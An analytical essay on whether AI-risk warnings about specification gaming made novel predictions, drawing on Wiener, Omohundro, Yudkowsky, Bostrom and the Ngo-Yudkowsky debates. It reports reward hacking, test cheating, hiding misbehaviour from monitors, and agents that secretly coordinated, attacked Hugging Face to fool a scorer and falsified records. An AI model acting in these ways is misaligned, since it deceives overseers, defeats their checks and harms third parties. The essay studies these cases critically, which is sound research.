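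Critics have treated the argument in the same way. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment published on LessWrong, tests it on human beings. If an AI could have any motive that a person can have, and all sufficiently intelligent systems have these drives, then people should have them too. But people certainly do not maximise expected utility. The assessment concludes that the argument needs further assumptions. This criticism does not depend on Eurisko.

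The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar approach in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that, with some qualifications, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis*, which draws on Omohundro's paper, is that agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

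### Machines as illustrations

Omohundro cited Eurisko in the part of *The Basic AI Drives* about "counterfeit utility". He describes one of Eurisko's rules, which claimed credit for other rules' successes, as a parasite. He illustrates counterfeiting with a chess robot, which presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to maximise that number, it can stop playing and just increase the number. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a lever and ignored food.

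Omohundro argues that a well-designed advanced system would guard against what Eurisko's parasitic rule did. If the chess robot's goal is to win games in the world, and it understands that the number in its memory is only a record, it will see that changing the number wins no games. It will then try to keep its own components from cheating. The Eurisko example is some evidence that parts of a program can corrupt the way it measures success, but his argument about what a rational system would do doesn't depend on it. Omohundro left Eurisko out of the talk and used only the rats and the chess robot.

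Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for several years when his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in 2008. He tells the story of the tanks in a section on technical failure, by which he means building a system that does not work as its designer believes. He warns in a note that the story may be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report, but adds that such failures are a real concern for people who build neural networks.

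He then applies the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested that machines could learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, and that this could form the basis of their motives. Yudkowsky objects that a powerful system with such a goal might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. The training examples would have fit both "happy people" and "shapes like these", just as the Army's photographs fit both tanks and cloudy weather.

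Yudkowsky uses the tank story to introduce the problem as well as to illustrate it, because readers learn from it what a technical failure is. His argument cannot depend much on the story, since he doubts that the events took place. It relies on the general point that a finite set of examples fits more than one concept, so it would still hold if someone had made the story up.

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes both Thompson's chip and the evolved radio while discussing whether we could avoid the dangers of AI by building only tools, programs with no goals of their own. He argues that a tool may still have to search for solutions that meet a formal criterion, and that a sufficiently powerful search may find one nobody intended. The circuits show that even a weak search can use physical effects that a human engineer would not have considered.

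Bostrom had already made the main argument about unintended solutions in chapter 8, using thought experiments. In one, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making us smile paralyses our faces into permanent smiles. Removing the circuit examples would not affect that argument, though it would make the reply about tools more speculative. The examples are therefore mostly illustrations, but they lend some support to the claim that searches find solutions their designers did not foresee.

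### Machines as evidence

The examples matter more to the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). Most of the writers worked at Google or OpenAI, and they wanted to discuss accidents without appealing to superintelligence, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Reward hacking is one of their five problems. They cite Thompson, and Bird and Layzell, for the finding that evolutionary methods often produce unexpected but formally correct solutions. In their version of the radio story, the researchers had asked for a circuit that would "keep time". They also cite work on advertising systems in which a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, making them more popular still. They mention learning programs that win video games by exploiting glitches, but do not name one.

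They infer from the spread of instances over so many fields that "reward hacking may be a deep and general problem", and they expect it to become more common as machines and their surroundings grow more complex. The inference would have no premise without these instances, though leaving out the radio alone would do little harm.

But Amodei and colleagues also argue from the causes of specification gaming. A machine can observe its surroundings only through its sensors, so a cleaning robot might gain reward by covering its camera. The more complicated a program is, the more likely it is to contain a bug that affects the reward. A measure that usually goes along with success may stop doing so once a machine tries to maximise it. For instance, if a robot's reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. The reward must also be computed somewhere in the physical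 world, where a sufficiently capable machine could tamper with it.

The examples and the list of causes support each other. The paper considers the objection that each failure is merely one designer's mistake, which can be fixed by choosing a better objective next time. It replies with the list of causes, which explains why competent designers in different fields would keep making the same kind of mistake. Without the examples, the causes would still give us a reason to expect reward hacking, but we would be less sure that it happens in practice.

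### Cited, known or only possible

Authors often know more than they cite in a particular text. Yudkowsky's chapter does not use Eurisko's parasitic rule, but he had discussed Eurisko elsewhere, including in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007). There he cites Lenat's 1983 article, which describes the rule, so he certainly knew of the program and very likely knew of the rule. Bostrom includes Eurisko in a table in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* because it had helped Lenat win tournaments of a game about designing space fleets. He must also have come across the parasitic rule in Omohundro's paper, which he had drawn on in 2012. He also knew the story of the tanks, because he was an editor of the volume that contains Yudkowsky's chapter.

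The table leaves out the thought experiments, and its last column covers only the four early cases. "Only possible" means that the case was in print but nothing in the texts discussed here suggests that the author knew of it.

| Text | Real or supposedly real cases, and where | Part they play in the argument | Known from elsewhere | Only possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Checkers program, which gamed nothing (p. 1356) | Premise for the claim that machines escape their makers' control, not for the warning about purposes | No earlier case of a gamed objective | None: all four came later |
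| Omohundro, 2008 | Eurisko's parasitic rule (section on counterfeit utility) | Illustrates a fault that advanced systems would try to prevent | Rats that stimulated their own brains, from the talk | Sims's creatures, bicycle, radio |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Tank photographs, perhaps apocryphal (section on technical failure) | Sets the problem and illustrates it | Eurisko, and very probably its parasitic rule | Sims's creatures, bicycle, radio |
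| Bostrom, 2014 | Thompson's chip and the evolved radio (chapter 10) | Mainly illustrates a conclusion argued for in chapter 8 | Eurisko's parasitic rule; the tank story | Sims's creatures, bicycle |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Thompson's chip, the evolved radio and advertising systems (section 4) | Premise for the claim that the problem is general | Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book, which they cite | Eurisko's rule, Sims's creatures, bicycle |

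Some entries in the last column are more likely than others. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, specialised in reinforcement learning, where the bicycle was a familiar example, so it would be surprising if he had never heard of it. There is much less evidence that Omohundro knew of the bicycle. Even a citation does not show when an author learned of a case, or whether he already held his view by then. Bostrom published his two theses two years before the book in which he describes the radio, but the case had already been in print for ten years when he published them.

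## Which AI risk predictions are novel under each criterion?

The general warning that machines will pursue the wrong purpose combines several claims, and a fact can support one of them without supporting the rest. At least four need separate treatment:

- The *gap claim*: optimisers, systems that search for whatever scores best on some measure, exploit gaps between that measure and what their designers want.
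- The *persistence claim*: they still do so when they are much more capable and work in a different way.
- The *awareness claim*: they do so even when they can state that their designers did not intend it.
- The *access claim*: they seek resources or access as a means to whatever goal they have.

Wiener made the gap claim in 1960. Amodei and colleagues made the persistence claim in 2016, when they predicted that reward hacking would become more common. Bostrom made the awareness claim in *Superintelligence*, where he imagined a machine that puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains because its goal is to make us happy. He wrote that the machine might understand that its programmers had meant something else, but its goal would still be to make us happy, not to do what they meant. Omohundro made the access claim in 2008.

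Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, restate the last three claims for the kind of system companies now build. They criticise most earlier writers for arguing from abstract concepts without connecting them to modern machine learning. In their version, a company trains a neural network on a lot of text and then rewards it for answers that people rate highly. People make mistakes, so the network may learn to exploit those mistakes to earn reward. If it also knows enough about its situation, such as what its supervisors look for, it could "behave as intended most of the time" and exploit flaws only where it predicts that nobody will notice. They call this *situationally-aware reward hacking*. They add that it may be crude and easy to detect at first, and that penalising it would teach systems which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

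None of the four claims implies that such machines will cause a catastrophe. Whether they do also depends on how capable they become and whether people can stop them.

### Gaming from 2016 to 2026

In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The case closely resembles the simulated bicycle that rode in circles in 1998.

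Designers can try to close such gaps by letting people judge the behaviour. Ngo and colleagues describe a 2017 attempt in which people watched through a camera and rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Similarly, language models trained on human feedback have produced text that people rated badly even though a learned measure of quality rated it very highly.

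In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported reward hacking by leading language models in its own tests. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* describes a separate test of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios, including a chess game and two in which a model faces being shut down. The results agreed with METR's. OpenAI's o3 gamed the tests far more than the other models, often even when instructed not to. But more capable models did not always game the tests more, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another language model judged the results, so some classifications may be wrong.

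In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half its attempts. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

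The time horizon therefore depends mostly on how METR scores the cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. If it counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, and the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 because several of the longest tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Cheating was common enough on the long tasks to change the estimate more than twentyfold, but the figures do not measure how often the model cheated. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its post, and it says the review did not change its conclusions.

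These tests differ from the boat race in two ways. The boat agent had no instruction against circling, whereas METR's definition covers strategies that the task rules out. The boat agent was also learning from the points it received, but METR tested a finished model that was no longer learning from its scores. Any tendency to seek high scores must therefore have come from the model's training or the wording of the task. METR thinks prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

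### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to do

In July 2026 OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

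Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts that include the reasoning each agent wrote before it acted. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required data without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings lists less common reasons, such as finding the solution to a specific task or obtaining shared infrastructure and credentials.

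This is the best evidence for the awareness claim so far. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. A system's written reasoning may not show everything that influences it, and Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read much of it. Still, if the agents had merely misunderstood the task, it would be strange for so many to write that an action was out of bounds and then take it.

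The evidence for the access claim is weaker. The agents sought access to servers, credentials and other people's computing space to pass a test, much as Omohundro's chess robot would acquire computing power to win. But their task was to break into software, so they may only have been doing what OpenAI had asked, to the wrong target. In its June post, METR distinguished overt cheating from systematic power-seeking, which it considered more worrying. Breaking into a company to pass one test falls somewhere between the two. It shows that the agents sought access for a particular purpose, but not that they would keep accumulating power after the test.

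Some of what happened does not follow from Omohundro's argument. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Some of these agents may have had nothing to lose, since they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. But Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports that agents were often interested in helping their peers even when doing so did not benefit their own task. A system that cared only about passing its own test would have no reason to help in those cases.

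### Is another case a new fact?

Every event of 2025 and 2026 is temporally novel for a text published in 2016 or earlier. It is also use-novel, because no author can have used it. The colour of the next white swan meets both criteria too, so the important question is whether an event is a new kind of fact or another instance of an old one.

Carrier proposes that a fact is a regular connection between two quantities. By that definition, the boat race was hardly a new fact after the bicycle, because in both cases the designers had rewarded something other than reaching the end. A new fact would be a connection between reward gaming and something nobody had varied before, such as a system's capability or its ability to describe its designers' intentions.

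Probabilities give a similar answer. Suppose that two people disagreed in 2016 about what would happen once machines could understand ordinary language. One expected gaming to persist, and gave a probability of 0.9 to seeing it in the first such models. The other expected machines that understand us to do what we mean, and gave it 0.3. (The numbers are invented.) If the models game their tests, the odds in favour of persistence rise by a factor of

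0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

After that, the doubter will expect the next model to behave in the same way. If he now gives this a probability of 0.8 and his opponent gives it 0.95, another case multiplies the odds by only

0.95 / 0.8 ≈ 1.2.

Someone who started at 50 per cent would have moved to 75 per cent after the first result and to about 78 per cent after the second. A hundred more cases from similar models would add much less evidence than a hundred independent cases.

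Cotra's essay shows that a case of a known kind can still be surprising. She already knew of many reward hacks and had written about such risks for years, yet she lists five things she had badly misjudged before the investigation: the number of agents, the amount of unauthorised communication, the agents' aims, their willingness to sacrifice their own chances, and their efforts to falsify records of what they had done. For instance, she had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

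A surprising fact supports a theory only if the theory gave us more reason to expect it than its rivals did. Nobody had derived 1,200 cooperating agents from the theory of optimisation, so this dramatic incident supports the warning less than it may seem to. The earlier texts did give us reason to expect its more general features, namely that agents would knowingly try to influence the scorer and would seek access in order to do so.

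The awareness claim does best on this test. Ngo and colleagues cite a forerunner from 2001, in which digital organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour while researchers were testing them and resume it afterwards. Those organisms could detect a test but could not represent what the researchers wanted. Agents that write that an action is unethical and then carry it out differ from them in kind, so their behaviour is not just another instance of a known fact.

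### Could the theory have done without the anecdotes?

Essential use-novelty requires a path to the claim that does not go through the examples. For part of the warning, such a path is short. Let s(x) be the score that a plan x earns, and let A be the set of plans that a system can find. An optimiser chooses the plan in A with the highest score. If A contains an unintended plan g, and

s(g) > s(x)

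for every intended plan x in A, the optimiser will not choose an intended plan. It makes no difference whether the optimiser is a program, an evolutionary process or a person.

A wider search makes it more likely that A contains such a plan. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw and outscores everything the designers had in mind. A system that tries 100 plans at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, whereas a system that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one. This argument supports the persistence claim without using anecdotes.

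However, the argument shows only what happens if the objective has such a flaw and the system searches for the highest score. A wider search may also find an intended plan that scores higher still, and designers may remove flaws faster than systems find them. Whether a language model, which begins by imitating human text, will end up searching for high scores is also an empirical question that logic alone can't settle. For example, people found, rather than deduced, that some of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible. No intended plan could succeed at those tasks, so any plan that passed had to be an unintended one.

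Whether the anecdotes were needed depends on how we state the claim. "Optimisers exploit any gap they find" follows from what we mean by an optimiser, so no observation could add to its support. "The objectives that people write usually have gaps, and the systems they train will exploit them" is an empirical claim. Wiener reached something like it before any of the early cases, which is better evidence that it can be reached without them than any later reconstruction. Amodei and colleagues relied partly on those cases.

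The other two claims need further assumptions. The awareness claim requires that a system can know what its designers want without being motivated by it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that this is possible, but not how often training will produce such systems. The access claim requires a system that plans several steps towards a goal, because a system that merely reacts to its surroundings has no reason to acquire anything for later.

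### Did rival views expect anything different?

Hardly anyone denied the gap claim outright. The boat race gives us no reason to prefer Wiener's view to Samuel's, because the obedient machines Samuel described would also circle in the lagoon if their programmer told them to maximise points.

People disagreed more about the persistence claim. Anyone who thought each case was one designer's mistake could expect the problem to fade as designers gained experience. Ten years after the boat race, METR found the problem more often than ever in a leading model. But new tests bring new mistakes, so people could keep this rival view by predicting slower improvement. A bolder rival view was that machines would do what we mean once they understood us.

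After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some critics argued that events had confirmed this bolder view. Papers about AI safety had often given the example of a household robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to, and GPT-4 usually understood unstated wishes of this sort. Defenders of the warning replied that they had never expected very capable machines to misunderstand us. Both sides can cite texts that support them. Yudkowsky's machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces has learned the wrong concept of happiness, whereas Bostrom's machine with the electrodes may know exactly what we meant. GPT-4 was evidence against the expectation that capable systems would fail to understand us, while the agents of July 2026 were evidence that some would understand and not comply, as others had expected. A writer who held both expectations should not get credit for the successful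 one alone.

A model that cheats on a programming test is compatible with some optimistic views of AI risk, such as Rohin Shah's, as well as with Yudkowsky's. In a written discussion from 2021, Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but both thought that reasoning about how to bring about outcomes becomes dangerous when aimed at a bad goal. Shah thought there was a fair chance that developers would aim it at a good enough goal without much special effort. He also expected that some measures would keep systems safe up to higher levels of intelligence, even if they did not solve the problem.

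Warnings about cheating are also hard to test because systems may learn to hide it. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Ngo and colleagues likewise predict crude cheating first and subtle cheating later. If both more and less detected cheating support the warning, the amount detected cannot test it. Popper made the same kind of complaint about Adler. METR's concern is still reasonable, since undetected cheating would leave a clean record. But a fall in detected cheating could count as evidence either way only if someone also tested whether the monitoring still worked, which METR says would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

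### The verdicts

The table pairs Wiener's gap claim with the machines from Eurisko to the boat race, the persistence claim of Amodei and colleagues with the language models of 2025 and 2026, and the other two claims with the agents of July 2026. Each verdict is about a kind of behaviour rather than an individual event, because all the events came after the texts.

| Criterion | Gap claim (Wiener, 1960) | Persistence claim (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) | Awareness claim (Bostrom, 2014) | Access claim (Omohundro, 2008) |
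|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal novelty | Yes for machines, though people had long done the same | Partly: gaming was known, but not in models that follow instructions in ordinary language | Yes: no machine of 2014 could discuss what its designers meant | Yes for machines, no for people and animals |
| Heuristic novelty (Zahar) | No: it was what Wiener was warning about | No: reward hacking was one of the paper's five problems | Doubtful: his problem was how a stated goal can go wrong | No, if his problem was what advanced systems would do |
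| Use-novelty (Worrall, 1978) | Yes: he argued from stories and invented cases | Not entirely: earlier cases of gaming are a premise | Yes: he used a thought experiment | Yes: he reasoned from goals in general |
| Essential use-novelty (later Worrall) | Yes: experience with incomplete orders is enough | Mostly: the list of causes leads to it, with less confidence | Yes, if a system can understand a wish without sharing it | Yes, if the system plans towards a goal |
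| Absent from the best rival (Musgrave) | No: Samuel's obedient machines would do the same | Yes, if the rival is that machines that understand us will do what we mean | Yes, against the same rival | Doubtful: the agents' task was to break into software |
| Functional novelty (Alai) | Low: the monkey's paw already suggested it | Moderate for the first language models, low for later ones | Fairly high | Moderate |
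| Endorsement novelty (Barnes) | Yes | No for gaming in general, yes for language models | Yes | Yes |

Zahar's criterion gives odd results for warnings. If an engineer sets out to discover whether a bridge will collapse and correctly calculates that it will, the collapse was part of her problem. It is therefore not novel by the wording of Zahar's definition, yet it clearly supports her calculation. The same would be true of almost any accurate warning, because people who issue warnings are usually trying to work out whether what they fear will happen.

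The persistence claim has the most evidence, but it is not the most novel, because the earliest evidence came from cases its authors already knew. The awareness claim is more novel under most criteria, but its evidence comes largely from one incident and from tests in which models ignored instructions not to cheat.

### Crisp abstractions and evocative metaphors

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published a series of written debates about AI risk. In these debates Richard Ngo, who later co-wrote the paper on deep learning, asked Yudkowsky for the kind of evidence that predictivists value. They were discussing a more general theory than specification gaming. Yudkowsky held that any system able to carry out very ambitious plans will predict the outcomes of its actions and choose actions based on how likely each outcome is and how much the system favours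 it. Expected utility theory expresses this idea mathematically.

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's published log, Ngo asked what successful predictions anybody had made with the theory. Yudkowsky answered that such predictions are rare because people have usually already made shallower versions of them. He compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. No other theory of the mind specifically implies this, and organisms could have turned out to enjoy rolling down hills instead, even if a sceptic may call it common sense and not an advance prediction.

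In effect, Yudkowsky was comparing rival theories, as Musgrave does, and imagining someone who does not yet know the fact, as Howson does. By either standard, a fact that everybody knows can be strong evidence.

Ngo agreed that fitting known data is important evidence, but he worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they have already seen. He thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. He said it would be strange if a theory led to such strong claims about things we cannot yet check but didn't help us understand anything we can. Yudkowsky replied that the theory leads to the same kind of claim about both. For example, it implies that if a regulation stops someone from making money, he will look for a way round it. When Ngo objected that any theory can fit the past, Yudkowsky said this is true only if people derive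 the theory's consequences incorrectly. Ngo answered that they were disputing precisely whether Yudkowsky had derived them correctly.

Yudkowsky also argued that we have to reason from the evidence we have, because there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and we had already seen the results of both. He said that someone lost in a forest should work out which way is north without waiting for a theory of forests that has passed controlled experiments, though with less confidence than if they had a map. Ngo thought that nobody having used the theory to make successful predictions about these examples was a worse omission because there were so few of them.

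Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in public comments, which Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce in their log. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity as the same kind of idea, and wrote that we should hold them to different standards. He argued that we should ask Newton how he knows that the planets move as his equations describe, rather than ask him to prove that calculus is powerful by showing some valuable object it had produced. In the same way, we should ask how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction.

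Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. He mentioned the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which seemed to him too poorly defined for anyone to derive robust predictions from it. He would have preferred a full explanation of Yudkowsky's idea, but that was hard to give, so he asked for impressive advance predictions instead. He wrote that he cared about such predictions because they help him distinguish "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

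Ngo's request reflects weak predictivism, since he would have accepted an explanation in place of a prediction. He wanted a sign of a merit he could not inspect directly, as the discovery of gallium was for Mendeleev's periodic table. His request also fits Douglas and Magnus's advice about theories stated in words.

Yudkowsky was right that the logical part of his argument does not need predictions. No experiment is needed to show that an optimiser takes the highest-scoring plan it finds. He was also right that evidence need not be new. But he thought Ngo should ask whether real systems come close to this abstraction, and that question is empirical. Yudkowsky's own record shows why it is hard to answer by argument alone. He acknowledged that he had concentrated on machines that improve themselves and had missed how far developers could get by using far more computing power. He regarded his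 argument about self-improvement as correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo pointed out that such an argument becomes incorrect if it relies on the unstated assumption that nothing else will matter first.

It also proved hard to find a test. In another of the 2021 debates, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it matched general human intelligence. Yudkowsky could not think of any, and said his view of the future did not imply that he should know such things. He gave some credit to the view of Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, partly because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about the language model GPT-3. But when Ngo proposed comparing GPT-3 with a person who had spent a month studying an economics textbook, he and Yudkowsky could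 not agree on what the comparison would show.

Yudkowsky made one advance prediction in the first debate. He wrote that an AI trained until it solves many new problems will tend to weigh outcomes and probabilities and use them to divide limited resources between competing plans. Some of what Wijk and colleagues found in 2026 fits this description. Agents that organised the risky experiments often looked for other agents that had little of their budget left and so had less to lose. The prediction was temporally novel because it was made in 2021, before these findings. But any competent organiser would do the same, so this is the kind of shallow success that Yudkowsky had said the theory would mostly have.

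Ngo's worry applies more strongly to what those agents were trying to maximise. Some acted as though they wanted to pass their own tests, and others as though they wanted the group to succeed. An observer who can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour can describe almost anything as the pursuit of a goal. Reward hacking is a more precise idea. METR could define cheating and classify a model's attempts by that definition, although the result depended on how well METR detected cheating and on exactly what each task allowed.
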